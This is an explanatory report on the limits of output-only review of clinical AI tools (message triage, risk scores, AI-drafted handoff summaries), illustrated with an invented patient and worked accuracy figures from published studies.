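# Relying on clinical AI when the clinician sees only the output: message triage, risk scores and handoff summaries

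## What the clinician sees, and what lies behind it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about patients and produces something for a health worker to act on. Three uses are now common. Message triage software labels, ranks or routes messages from patients before a clinician reads them. A risk score is a computed estimate of how likely a patient is to have a particular event, such as an unplanned return to hospital, within a set period. A handoff summary, such as a discharge summary, describes a patient's case for the clinician or team taking over.

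The clinician sees only a label, a number or a few paragraphs. The data path is everything between the patient and that displayed output. Output-only review means judging the output without looking at the data it came from, and hospitals increasingly depend on it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to reviewer, the "final filter" for errors, often with limited insight into how the software reached its result.

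### Who uses the tools, and for what

Triage labels mostly serve nurses. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reported in February 2026 that nurses at Duke's endocrinology clinic see a predicted category beside each message before they open it. They sort by category, answer similar requests in batches and pull out whatever looks time-sensitive, so the label affects who answers a message and how soon. Kaiser Permanente Northern California labels messages on a far larger scale. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) covers 4.7 million messages from five months of 2023. The software labelled 32.8% of them as concerning medications and 7.6% as emergent (a message can carry both labels), and routed messages to pharmacists, medical assistants and other staff. Those staff resolved nearly a third of the messages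 they handled before the patient's own physician saw them.

Risk scores go to ward nurses, physicians and the teams that respond to deteriorating patients. One of the most widely used comes from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, and predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model silently in Mass General Brigham's hospitals, where it scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In live use, a score above a cutoff would prompt a clinician to examine the patient.

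*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how handoff summaries are produced at three hospitals in Taiwan. At the end of a shift, a nurse clicks a button, and a large language model (software that generates text, here Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) fills in the patient's history, recent results, wounds and recommended care. The nurse corrects and confirms the draft, which the next nurse uses to take over the patient's care.

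Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals and found that 81% used some form of AI. Seventy percent used it to predict risks for inpatients and 59% to identify high-risk outpatients. Fewer used it for summaries, with 34% generating discharge summaries for patients, 33% summarising charts for nursing handoffs and 26% summarising them for transitions of care. These figures count hospitals that use a tool at all, so they give little indication of how many patients each tool is used for. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians said they use AI to generate chart summaries.

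The hospital survey did not list message triage among the uses of AI, and the evidence for its spread comes from individual health systems. These include Duke, Kaiser and Vanderbilt Health, which has built an assistant that pairs each patient's question with the institution's triage protocols and draws out details that staff would otherwise have to ask for later.

The people who act on these outputs rarely work where the model was made. According to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the US federal office for health information technology (ONC), 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from the company that supplied their record system. Of all the hospitals using predictive AI, 82% had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models, and 71% had done so for all or most.

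### An invented patient

Mrs Dunn, an invented patient, is 68 and has just gone home from hospital on a new anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. She has also taken low-dose aspirin for years. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding, so on her second day in hospital a cardiologist wrote in the chart that she should stop the aspirin. Software drafted her discharge summary without that instruction, and a junior doctor signed it.

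Nine days later, a laboratory near her home measures her haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, and finds it well below the hospital's last value. The result reaches her electronic record but isn't mapped to an input of the hospital's risk model, which still produces an unremarkable score. That evening she writes through the patient portal that she is tired all the time and her stools have turned dark, and asks whether the new tablets could be the cause. The triage software labels her message a medication question.

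Tiredness and dark stools in someone on an anticoagulant suggest bleeding in the gut until somebody rules it out. A clinician who had the message, the blood result and the cardiologist's note together would very probably think of it. But the patient's family doctor has only the summary, a care manager has only the score, and a triage nurse has only the label.

### The data path, stage by stage

**Recording.** Information has to be written down before it can reach the AI. *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms* (2024) points out that care received outside a health system is missing from the record if nobody enters it later. Mrs Dunn buys her aspirin at a supermarket, so no pharmacy record shows it. The cardiologist knew about it only from asking her.

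**Extraction.** Software then copies part of the record, and it may copy too little. The Taiwanese system fetches laboratory results from the last 48 hours, vital signs from the last 8 and radiology reports from the last 24. If it finds no radiology findings, it is instructed to print "No radiology reports available." It could therefore print this even when the record contains a report of a scan from the day before yesterday. Other gaps may appear only when a model runs on live data. When a Danish team connected a leukaemia model with 84 inputs to a working record system, key inputs were missing far more often than the team had expected, according to *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (2024).

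**Mapping of codes.** Hospitals and laboratories store the same test under different names, so somebody has to match each local name to the correct model input. Dutta and colleagues did this for the sepsis model before training it on their own patients. Engineers can make the software stop with an error when a name has no match. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* (2026) recommends this "fail-loud" design after work on infection data in a Chinese district hospital. The alternative is to drop the value and continue, as happens with Mrs Dunn's haemoglobin.

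A risk model still has to handle the missing value. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026), a study of models that predict death in intensive care, filled in any unmeasured input with the average from the training data. The sepsis model treats a patient with no recorded oxygen delivery as breathing room air. Such rules are often sensible, since staff tend not to order a test for a patient who looks well. But Mrs Dunn did have the test, and the model is now using an average haemoglobin in place of her worrying one. The intensive-care models also received a count of how often each input was measured, so a count of zero could affect the prediction. A clinician looking at the score may have no sign that a value was missing.

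A language model fails differently at this stage. The software that drafted Mrs Dunn's discharge summary was given the cardiologist's note, but the fluent page it produced left out the instruction about aspirin.

**The threshold.** Many tools compute a number and compare it with a cutoff. If the cutoff is too high, urgent cases pass as routine. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that developers at Kaiser's medical group in Southern California chose to accept more false alarms on their triage tool's high-acuity labels, because missing a message about, say, shortness of breath is worse than an unnecessary look. Mrs Dunn's clinic has a stricter cutoff. Her words about dark stools raised the computed urgency, but not enough to reach it, so only the medication label appeared.

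**The display.** The last step is choosing what to show. Amsterdam UMC's heart clinic has a model that runs each morning on the day's patients, for now without influencing care. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes its output as a probability of unplanned hospitalisation or death within two years, together with the five inputs that influenced it most. That list could expose a wrong input that had driven a score up, but it would be less help to Mrs Dunn. A haemoglobin value filled in at the average barely changes a score, so it would probably never be among the five, and the display would leave out the input her clinician most needs to know about.

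### Cannot look, does not look, does not know to look

"The clinician did not see the data" covers three quite different situations.

Sometimes the clinician cannot open the source. Mrs Dunn's family doctor works outside the hospital and has no login for its record system, so the doctor cannot read the cardiologist's note. Documentation about a model does not replace access to the patient's record. Epic's customers can read full details of how the company developed the sepsis model, but they cannot learn from those details which of a patient's results failed to arrive that morning.

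Perhaps more often, the clinician could open the source but does not. The Taiwanese nurses work in the hospitals that hold the data. Their drafts draw on nine separate systems, and nurses spent an average of about 1.0 to 2.2 minutes reviewing, revising and confirming each one, depending on hospital, shift and month. They were plainly reading the drafts, because they edited between 51% and 86% of them before confirming. But an edit does not show whether the nurse checked the source, since a nurse can fix a clumsy sentence without knowing that a result is missing. Reasons for not checking include time pressure and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated output, or the lack of one, instead of checking for oneself.

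A clinician may not know that there is anything to open. Duke's team writes that its tool "operates quietly in the background", which it means as praise, and the praise is mostly deserved. The nurses there at least see the label. A physician who receives only the messages that the software and other staff have passed on does not see the labels on the rest, and has no reason to look for Mrs Dunn's message.

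These clinicians need different remedies. A login helps the family doctor, but a nurse with two minutes per patient would benefit from more time instead, and more time would not help the physician who has never heard of the message.

### Drafting and acting

Tools also differ in whether they need approval before they take effect. A tool that drafts for approval has no effect until a person accepts its work. In Taiwan, for example, a handoff document stays unfinished until the nurse clicks "Confirm". Other tools act unless someone intervenes. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, an article from the Association of Health Care Journalists, gives an example from the University of California, San Francisco, where scheduling software double-booked the slots of patients it predicted would probably not turn up. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician.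 The health system chose instead to offer likely no-shows flexible times and help with transport.

The same software can move from informing staff to acting on its own. Duke's labels currently only inform the nurses, but the team is working with Epic on automatic routing for scheduling requests, insurance authorisations and forms. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that a system should first observe and raise alerts, then make recommendations under human review, and act within fixed limits only after there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely.

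Evidence that a triage tool is accurate enough to assist a clinician may not be enough to justify using it alone. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested triage tools on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and set separate targets for triage with and without a clinician. Two configurations met the target for use with clinicians reviewing every flagged message, but none was accurate enough to work unassisted.

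Clinicians check the cases a tool flags, but its decision not to flag a case takes effect without review. A doctor had to sign Mrs Dunn's draft discharge summary, but nobody had to approve her score staying below the cutoff or her message waiting with the refill requests.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Developers and hospitals measure accuracy over many patients, so one woman's lost haemoglobin would not visibly move any of the usual figures. They are still the main evidence about whether a tool works. The results of Dutta and colleagues, at a cutoff of 9 on the sepsis model's scale, come to roughly this for every 1,000 hospital visits:

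| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 187 | 211 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 784 | 789 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 24 of 29, or about 82%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 784 of 971, or about 81%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 24 of 211, or about 11%. It falls when the condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.
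- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The sepsis model's 0.89 means that in 89 of 100 such pairs the patient with sepsis has the higher score.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should go on to have the event.

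A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. A nurse who read the sepsis model's score of 60 as a 60% risk would overestimate the risk, because no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any cutoff.

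## Which errors can be noticed from the output alone

A hospital can learn from accuracy figures how often a tool is wrong. Spotting the particular output that is wrong falls to the clinician who reads it. There is a simple argument that this clinician will often fail, however careful they are:

1. A reader notices an error only if the output clashes with something the reader has.
2. In output-only review, the reader has the text itself, medical knowledge, and whatever they know about the patient from elsewhere.
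3. Many errors clash with none of these.
4. So care and attention alone cannot catch them.

### Why there has to be a clash

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes an example from outside medicine, in which experts tested a system that answers questions about research papers. The system often invented parts of its references, such as journal names and authors, but the experts rarely noticed. One who did found mistakes in their own name, which they could check from memory.

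A reader's vague unease about an output, if no clash prompted it, arises just as often when the output is correct. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the general principle that if two accounts fit all the available evidence, no procedure that uses only that evidence can be sure of picking the true one. For example, two patients newly on an anticoagulant might have discharge summaries that match word for word, although one patient's chart contains an instruction to stop aspirin and the other patient has never taken it. A family doctor who knows nothing more about either patient cannot tell which summary is incomplete, and so can only query both or neither.

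*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a language model reviewed 300 clinical texts with no source to check them against. Physicians labelled 156 of the texts as containing one wrong statement. With the cutoff set so that the model flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51% of the wrong ones, so many of these errors conflicted with medical knowledge or with the rest of the text. The researchers also compared two versions of the instructions, one of which told the model to look for missing information as well. That version flagged 97% of the wrong texts and 73% of the correct ones, compared with 88% and 53% for the other version. At equal false-alarm rates, the two versions caught the same share of errors, so the added instruction made the model stricter but no better at telling correct texts from wrong ones.

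### Sorting errors by what would expose them

Researchers usually classify errors in clinical text by comparing it with the patient's record. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) grades each sentence of a discharge summary as explicitly supported by the record, indirectly supported, unsupported or contradicted. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) separates unsupported conditions, procedures and medications from facts that the source contradicts. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) divides unsupported statements into invented facts, reversed facts, invented causes and mixed-up topics, and counts omissions separately.

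These schemes suit people who have the record open, but they can mislead anyone who wants to know which errors a reader will notice from the output alone. Ye and colleagues grade errors that contradict the record as the most critical and call them definitively identifiable. One of their examples is a patient's aspirin dose changed from 81 mg to 325 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so a reader without the record would see nothing wrong.

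Clinicians who review only the output need errors sorted differently, by what would reveal them. A fabrication (often called a hallucination) here means a statement that nothing in the record supports, and an omission means a clinically relevant fact that is in the record but missing from the output. The examples are variations on Mrs Dunn's case.

| Error | Example | What would expose it | Does the reader have that? |
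|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory text | "No regular medicines" above a list containing the anticoagulant | The rest of the text | Yes |
| Implausible fabrication | A dose fifty times the usual one | Medical knowledge | Yes |
| Plausible fabrication | An invented cardiology appointment | The record, or the patient | Rarely |
| Omission | No instruction to stop aspirin | The record | No, unless the reader expects the item |
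| Stale data | Last month's haemoglobin given as current | A date, or the newer result | Only if the output shows dates |
| Wrong patient | Another woman's blood result in the risk score | A detail that does not fit | Sometimes |
| Wrong ranking | A message about bleeding behind refill requests | The low-ranked messages themselves | Not until somebody opens them |

Contradictions are the easiest errors to notice, though noticing one doesn't settle which statement is true. Asgari and colleagues, who worked for the documentation company Tortus AI, found that 56 of 191 unsupported sentences in notes by the language model GPT-4 had reversed a fact. They warn that someone who was not at the consultation may struggle to tell the true version from the false one. If the note contains only the false version, the reader sees no contradiction. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular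 fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes automatic checks for summaries, including one for clinical states that cannot occur together. A reader could make that check from the text alone, but the checks on copied numbers, the order of events and missing facts need the patient's record.

Plausible fabrications are a bigger problem, because language models learn to produce text that fits its context. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, includes a summary that attributed an increase in a diabetes drug to "worsening control". According to the full record, the dose was increased because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet happened. Worsening control is a common reason to increase that drug, so the summary alone gave a reader no reason to doubt it. The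 GPT-4 summaries in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* contained invented follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, and one reported a negative HINTS exam (a bedside test of eye movements in dizzy patients) as positive. In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a physician reported that a summary described a narrowed heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note had graded it as severe, though either grade would have looked normal in the summary.

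A clinician who sees only the summary usually cannot notice an omission. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes finding one as going through the chart, deciding which facts matter, and checking whether the summary covers them. Without the chart, a reader can notice only the absence of something they expected to see. An empty allergies box is conspicuous, and an experienced doctor may wonder why a summary for a patient with a new anticoagulant gives no date for a follow-up blood test. Mrs Dunn's summary had no empty box to show that aspirin was missing.

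Omissions do not seem especially hard for people to notice when they have something to compare the text with. The ten physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues commented on missing information 46 times and on erroneous information only 5 times, but they had the source notes in the same system. One physician complained that the summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which appeared in one of those notes. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing draft replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both. Reviewers can at least compare a reply with the patient's question.

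Stale data is information that was once true but no longer is. At a shift change, the plan for one emergency patient was to await blood tests and psychiatric advice. The summary presented this as the final plan, but the final plan was that the patient could safely go home. Mukundan and colleagues mention an old medication presented as current. Knowing the patient can make this kind of error harder to notice, because the outdated fact may match what the doctor remembers.

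A reader is more likely to notice another patient's data when the two patients are very different. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which 23 of the 356 very serious mistakes that patients found in their notes involved notes about the wrong patient. One woman's notes described a man with a history of binge drinking, which any clinician who had met her would have questioned. Two women of the same age with the same heart condition would be much harder to tell apart, and a risk score doesn't show whose blood results were used to calculate it.

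A ranking error is obvious to anyone who reads the message. A nurse who opens Mrs Dunn's message will see at once that "medication question" describes it poorly, but by then the label has already delayed the opening. To catch such errors in time, nurses would have to read the low-ranked messages promptly, which is the work the tool is meant to spare them.

If clinicians catch only the errors visible in the output, the outputs they accept should contain a different mix of errors from the ones they reject. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, found hints of this at Stanford. They listed 59 kinds of error in AI-drafted replies to patients and used a language model to label 1,570 drafts. The drafts that clinicians used had fewer errors overall than the ones they discarded, and relatively fewer wrong names and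 facts from another patient's chart. Missed escalation, where a reply fails to direct the patient to more urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts. The difference was about one percentage point, and the 132 used drafts had only 36 labelled errors, so the pattern is consistent with the argument but is weak evidence for it.

### Knowing the patient, asking the patient, waiting for the outcome

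Clinicians who already know a patient can notice some errors that a stranger would miss. A family doctor who had heard Mrs Dunn mention her aspirin would see a new anticoagulant in the summary and ask about it. This is a safeguard where the same doctor looks after the same people for years. Handoff summaries, however, are largely for clinicians who don't know the patient yet, and a triage nurse may never have spoken to the person who sent the message. Errors can still be hard to detect when the patient is in the room. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of electronic prescribing in an Australian health district, describes reports from some staff that nurses found errors hard to detect because they had to work out the intended prescription from the recorded one.

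Patients can correct errors themselves, and some do it impressively well. Bell and colleagues surveyed 22,889 patients who had read their visit notes, and 21% reported finding a mistake. One patient noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two lymph nodes with cancer while the detailed report listed three, a difference that changed the treatment options. The physician had read only the summary. (These are mistakes as patients perceived them, and only about a fifth of the people invited answered the survey.)

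To catch an error, the patient has to see the output, recognise the mistake and speak up. Patients often receive their discharge summaries, but Mrs Dunn does not know that software has labelled her message or given her a risk score. To notice that the sentence about aspirin is missing, she would already have to know that aspirin matters, which is what the sentence was meant to tell her. Patients with no more than a high-school education were a little over half as likely to report a serious mistake as those with a four-year degree, and better notes seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. In a national Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42% of people who found an error or omission did nothing about it. Asking patients directly avoids some of these problems, since Mrs Dunn might be able to answer a question such as "Did the hospital tell you to stop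 any of your medicines?"

Outcomes can eventually reveal an error, and sometimes they do so quickly and completely. A clinic that predicts missed appointments knows by the evening who turned up, both among the patients it expected to miss and among the rest. Mrs Dunn's case is more typical of clinical work. She may bleed for weeks and then go to a different hospital, where the staff have no reason to contact the junior doctor who signed her summary. Even if the doctor did hear about it, bleeding is a known risk of anticoagulants, so it would not show that the summary was missing a sentence.

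Feedback is also selective, because clinicians examine the patients a tool flags and learn little about the others. With the sepsis model, only about one in 160 unflagged hospital visits involved sepsis. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, but a nurse would have to follow about 160 of these visits to the end, on average, to see one missed case. Nearly nine in ten alarms would be false, so the nurse would learn from experience that the tool raises too many alarms.

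*Constructivist Coding*, a laboratory study in *Psychological Science*, found a more encouraging result. Selective feedback did not impair people's performance in a simple decision task, apparently because they used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they had not seen. Clinicians presumably do the same, which helps if they are right about the unseen cases. But someone who doesn't know that a blood test can be unmapped will assume that the score includes its result.

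### How many errors are left

The damage can be put into a formula. Suppose that a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and that the reviewer objects to a share *d* of the wrong outputs (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the correct ones (the false-objection rate). The reviewer then accepts *e*(1 − *d*) wrong outputs and (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) correct ones. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore:

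*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong (*e* = 10%). A reviewer who objects to 5% of the correct outputs accepts the other 855. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, they also accept 70 wrong outputs, so about 7.6% of the 925 accepted outputs are wrong. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, they accept only 10 wrong outputs, and the share falls to about 1.2%.

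When *d* equals *f*, the error rate after review is still *e*, and the review has only added work. The family doctor with the two identical summaries is in this position, because a reader who has nothing that conflicts with an error objects to it no more often than to a correct output. One of the automated judges that Fox and colleagues tested came close to this even though it had the consultation transcript. It flagged 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. If 10% of notes had an omission, screening with this judge would reduce the share only to about 8.9% among the notes it passed, and would send back nearly a third of the complete notes.

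Now suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong outputs contain only errors that don't clash with anything. A reader who never misses a clash catches the other 40, plus 3 of the 60 by luck (the same 5% rate as for correct outputs). That leaves 57 wrong outputs among the remaining 912, or about 6.3%. Without new information, even a perfectly attentive reader cannot lower the share of errors from 10% to less than that. The figure of 60 is invented, and the real proportion will vary a lot between tools and readers.

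### What a second reader adds

Hospitals often respond to errors by adding another check. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each catches 30 of the 100 wrong outputs, and an objection from either one stops an output. If both object to exactly the same outputs, the second reviewer adds nothing, and 7.6% of accepted outputs are still wrong. If their detections and false objections are independent, they accept 49 wrong outputs and about 812 correct ones, so 5.7% of accepted outputs are wrong. If the second reviewer catches 30 errors that the first missed, they accept 40 wrong outputs, and the share falls to 4.7%.

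With two people reading the same page, the result will fall somewhere between the first two. Their lapses of attention are partly independent, so the second reader may well spot a contradiction that the first one missed. But neither can see an error that clashes with nothing on the page. In the example with 60 such errors, the share would stay at 6.3% or above even with ten readers, because every reader objects to these errors and to correct outputs at the same rate.

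Experiments with automated reviewers support the same conclusion. Fox and colleagues gave their best simple judge pairs of notes that were identical except for one missing fact. The judge gave the incomplete note the lower score about 59% of the time when asked once, and 63% when they combined eight answers (chance would be 50%). The model did better when it first had to list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. With this procedure, it caught 37% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6%. The judge with eight combined answers had caught 8% at a similar false-alarm rate.

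Chen and colleagues at Stanford instead changed the information their automated checker received, giving it up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. Judged against one physician's review of 100 messages, the checker then found 58% of specific errors, up from 29%. The share of its objections that were correct also rose, from 23% to 44%, as one would expect if the old replies gave it something real to compare the drafts with. It still missed many breaches of local workflow, parts of which staff had never written down.

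Some human checks already work like this. In the Australian study, pharmacists found errors during medication reconciliation, when they compared the prescriptions with the medicines a patient actually takes. A second doctor reading Mrs Dunn's discharge summary would very probably have signed it too, but a pharmacist who rang her to ask what she was taking would have heard about the aspirin.

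## Message triage: the urgent message that never reaches the top

A pharmacist's phone call can help only the patients someone decides to call, and when patients write in, software increasingly influences who gets attention first. Clinics have good reason to want help with the growing number of messages. *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*, from AONL, the US association of nurse leaders, reports that patients wrote an average of 0.99 messages a year in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025.

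### How the software sorts

The simplest programs label messages by topic. At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, developers trained one on more than 20,000 messages that nurses with triage experience had annotated. It now recognises 31 kinds of content, from blood pressure to sore throats. The developers added a label only where staff had a set way of handling that kind of message.

A topic label gives little indication of urgency. Apathy, Hicks and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* that a "logistics" label could cover a request for an urgent appointment during a flare-up, a cancellation, or a warning that the patient will be ten minutes late. The "medication question" label has the same weakness. At Kaiser, about two in five messages labelled emergent were also labelled medication, so Mrs Dunn's mixture of a question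 about tablets and a worrying symptom is quite ordinary.

Other programs use cutoffs to sort messages into classes such as urgent, medium and non-urgent. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, see two problems with this. Clinicians disagree about what counts as urgent, so classes that suit one clinic may not suit another. Messages within a class also have no order, so a nurse with 40 "urgent" messages gets no help choosing which to open first.

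Their alternative is to have a language model compare two messages at a time and pick the patient who needs attention sooner. The program compares every message with every other one and sorts them by the share of comparisons each wins. An inbox of *n* messages needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 435 for 30 messages. Because the order in which a model reads two messages can affect its choice, one version of the method asks about each pair twice, once in each order. Another version uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If two messages have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the chance that the first is more urgent is:

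1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%.

A ranking needs no cutoff, but it can still put an urgent message at the bottom. It will also put some message at the top even when none of the patients who wrote is seriously ill. Gatto and colleagues assume that clinicians will get through all the messages within perhaps two or three business days, which is a long time for someone who may be bleeding.

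To test such rankings, the team built PMR-Bench, a collection of 1,569 messages rated on a six-level scale from "emergency attention needed" to "no medical attention needed". Small language models the team trained for the task scored 15 or 16 points higher at sorting inboxes than models of the same size without that training. All the models did worse on pairs of messages that were closer in urgency.

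The benchmark differs from a working inbox. Of its messages, 1,121 come from a Reddit forum and 388 from one regional hospital, and members of the team wrote the other 60. For the forum and hospital messages, a language model inferred the urgency from a clinician's reply. If the clinician sent the patient to the emergency department, for example, the message counts as level 1. If the clinician underestimated the problem, the label understates the urgency, and a message that nobody answered cannot be labelled this way. The team also kept only messages about new symptoms, which leaves out the refill requests and forms that surround Mrs Dunn's message.

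Each hospital message comes with the patient's diagnoses and medication list, which is more realistic than in many earlier tests. A model could use these to work out that Mrs Dunn's "new tablets" are an anticoagulant, but it would still have no record of the aspirin from the supermarket.

### Messages that never reach the physician

Sorting can also determine who reads a message. Nearly a third of the messages that Kaiser's regional staff evaluated never reached the physician's inbox. Medical assistants, pharmacists, telephone service representatives and physicians on the regional team read them instead. Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process* presents this as a relief for busy doctors, and it probably is.

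The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the person who opens a message can recognise a problem that the label doesn't mention. A pharmacist who read Mrs Dunn's message would very probably connect dark stools with an anticoagulant, but a service representative might see only a question about tablets and put it with the others.

The software gave no label to 22.4% of messages, or about 1.05 million. A missing label could mean that no label exists for the message's topic or that the software failed to recognise the topic. The regional staff evaluated about 4.8 million messages, far more than the software labelled, so they presumably saw many of the unlabelled ones too. Liu and colleagues say that the programme needs to handle unlabelled messages and messages with several topics better. Their article gives label counts but doesn't report what share of the truly urgent messages were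 labelled "emergent".

### Ten thousand messages

A hypothetical clinic illustrates what that missing figure would mean. It receives 10,000 messages, 2% of them urgent, and its software has 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 784 | 964 |
| Routine queue | 20 | 9,016 | 9,036 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The software sorts about 92% of the messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%, because only 2% of the messages are urgent.

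As with the sepsis alarms, nurses see far more false alarms than misses. About four in five of the 964 flagged messages are not urgent, while the 20 missed urgent messages are scattered through the routine queue, roughly one in every 450 messages. A nurse who opens one of these a day or two later may well be horrified, but can easily blame the delay on a slow queue.

This imbalance can make the software worse over time. Suppose the nurses reasonably complain about false alarms, and the clinic raises the cutoff until sensitivity is 75% and specificity 97%. Flags fall from 964 to 444, and the share that are correct rises from 19% to 34%. Everyone who works with the flags will think the tool has improved. But the number of urgent messages in the routine queue has risen from 20 to 50, and nobody will know unless someone reviews a sample of that queue.

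### Faster replies in California and New York

The Southern California Permanente Medical Group made the opposite choice with its Smart Messaging Tool, accepting extra false alarms even though they lowered the tool's scores on the usual performance measures. TechTarget reports results from the tool's first two years, covering more than 3 million messages from over a million patients. The tool classified messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 44% when the group relied on patients to mark their own messages as urgent.

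Patients often can't judge how urgent their symptoms are. In The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*, the physician Khang Nguyen gives the example of someone who writes that they feel weak and can't move an arm. That person may not know how little time they have to get to an emergency room.

The delay for high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5. TechTarget describes this delay as the time clinicians took to respond, while The Permanente Federation describes it as the time they took to receive and read the message. The improvement is large by either definition. Some of it may come from the group's new Centralized Messaging Hub, where clinicians handle a broad range of messages, since a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the extra staff.

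Neither result measures how many urgent messages the tool misses. The accuracy figure combines urgent and routine messages. The 17 hours saved could also be misleading if the software decided which messages were high-acuity, because the average would then leave out every urgent message the software failed to flag, and those probably waited longest.

The same doubt applies to a tool at NYU Langone Health. *Developing artificial intelligence to help prioritise patient portal messages*, a summary of work by Yang, So and Zhang (2024), describes a model trained on more than 40,000 messages to pick out signs of serious illness, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. The model's result appears in an extra column of the nurses' inbox, which they can sort by. Outside business hours, the median time before someone read a high-acuity message fell from 66 minutes to 22.

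Mrs Dunn wrote in the evening, so she needed this kind of gain. But a median doesn't show how long the slowest messages wait. According to the same summary, messages sent out of hours often sat unread until the next working day before the tool arrived, even though the median wait was only about an hour. A few missed messages could wait just as long now without affecting the 22-minute median.

### How many urgent messages software misses

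Basu and colleagues could count the hazards each method missed because three physicians had independently read all 2,000 of the study's messages from Medicaid patients without seeing any software's output. According to the final labels, 8.2% of the messages contained a hazard.

| Method | Messages sent for review, per 1,000 | Hazards missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 21 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5, with instructions to put safety first | 153 | 56 |
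| A simple statistical classifier with a low cutoff | 729 | 12 |
| Review if at least two of 13 tools flag the message | 878 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 caught 32% of the hazards, more than the other two language models in the study. The classifier's low cutoff reduced the misses to 12 per 1,000, but clinicians would then have to review nearly three-quarters of the messages first, so the tool would do little to prioritize them. Combining the tools did not eliminate the misses either. The 244 messages flagged by one or none of the 13 tools still contained 10 hazards, a rate of 4.1%, which is half the rate in the whole set.

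These results are much worse than those of the invented clinic's software. With GPT-5.5's sensitivity, the clinic would catch about 64 of its 200 urgent messages and leave 136 in the routine queue.

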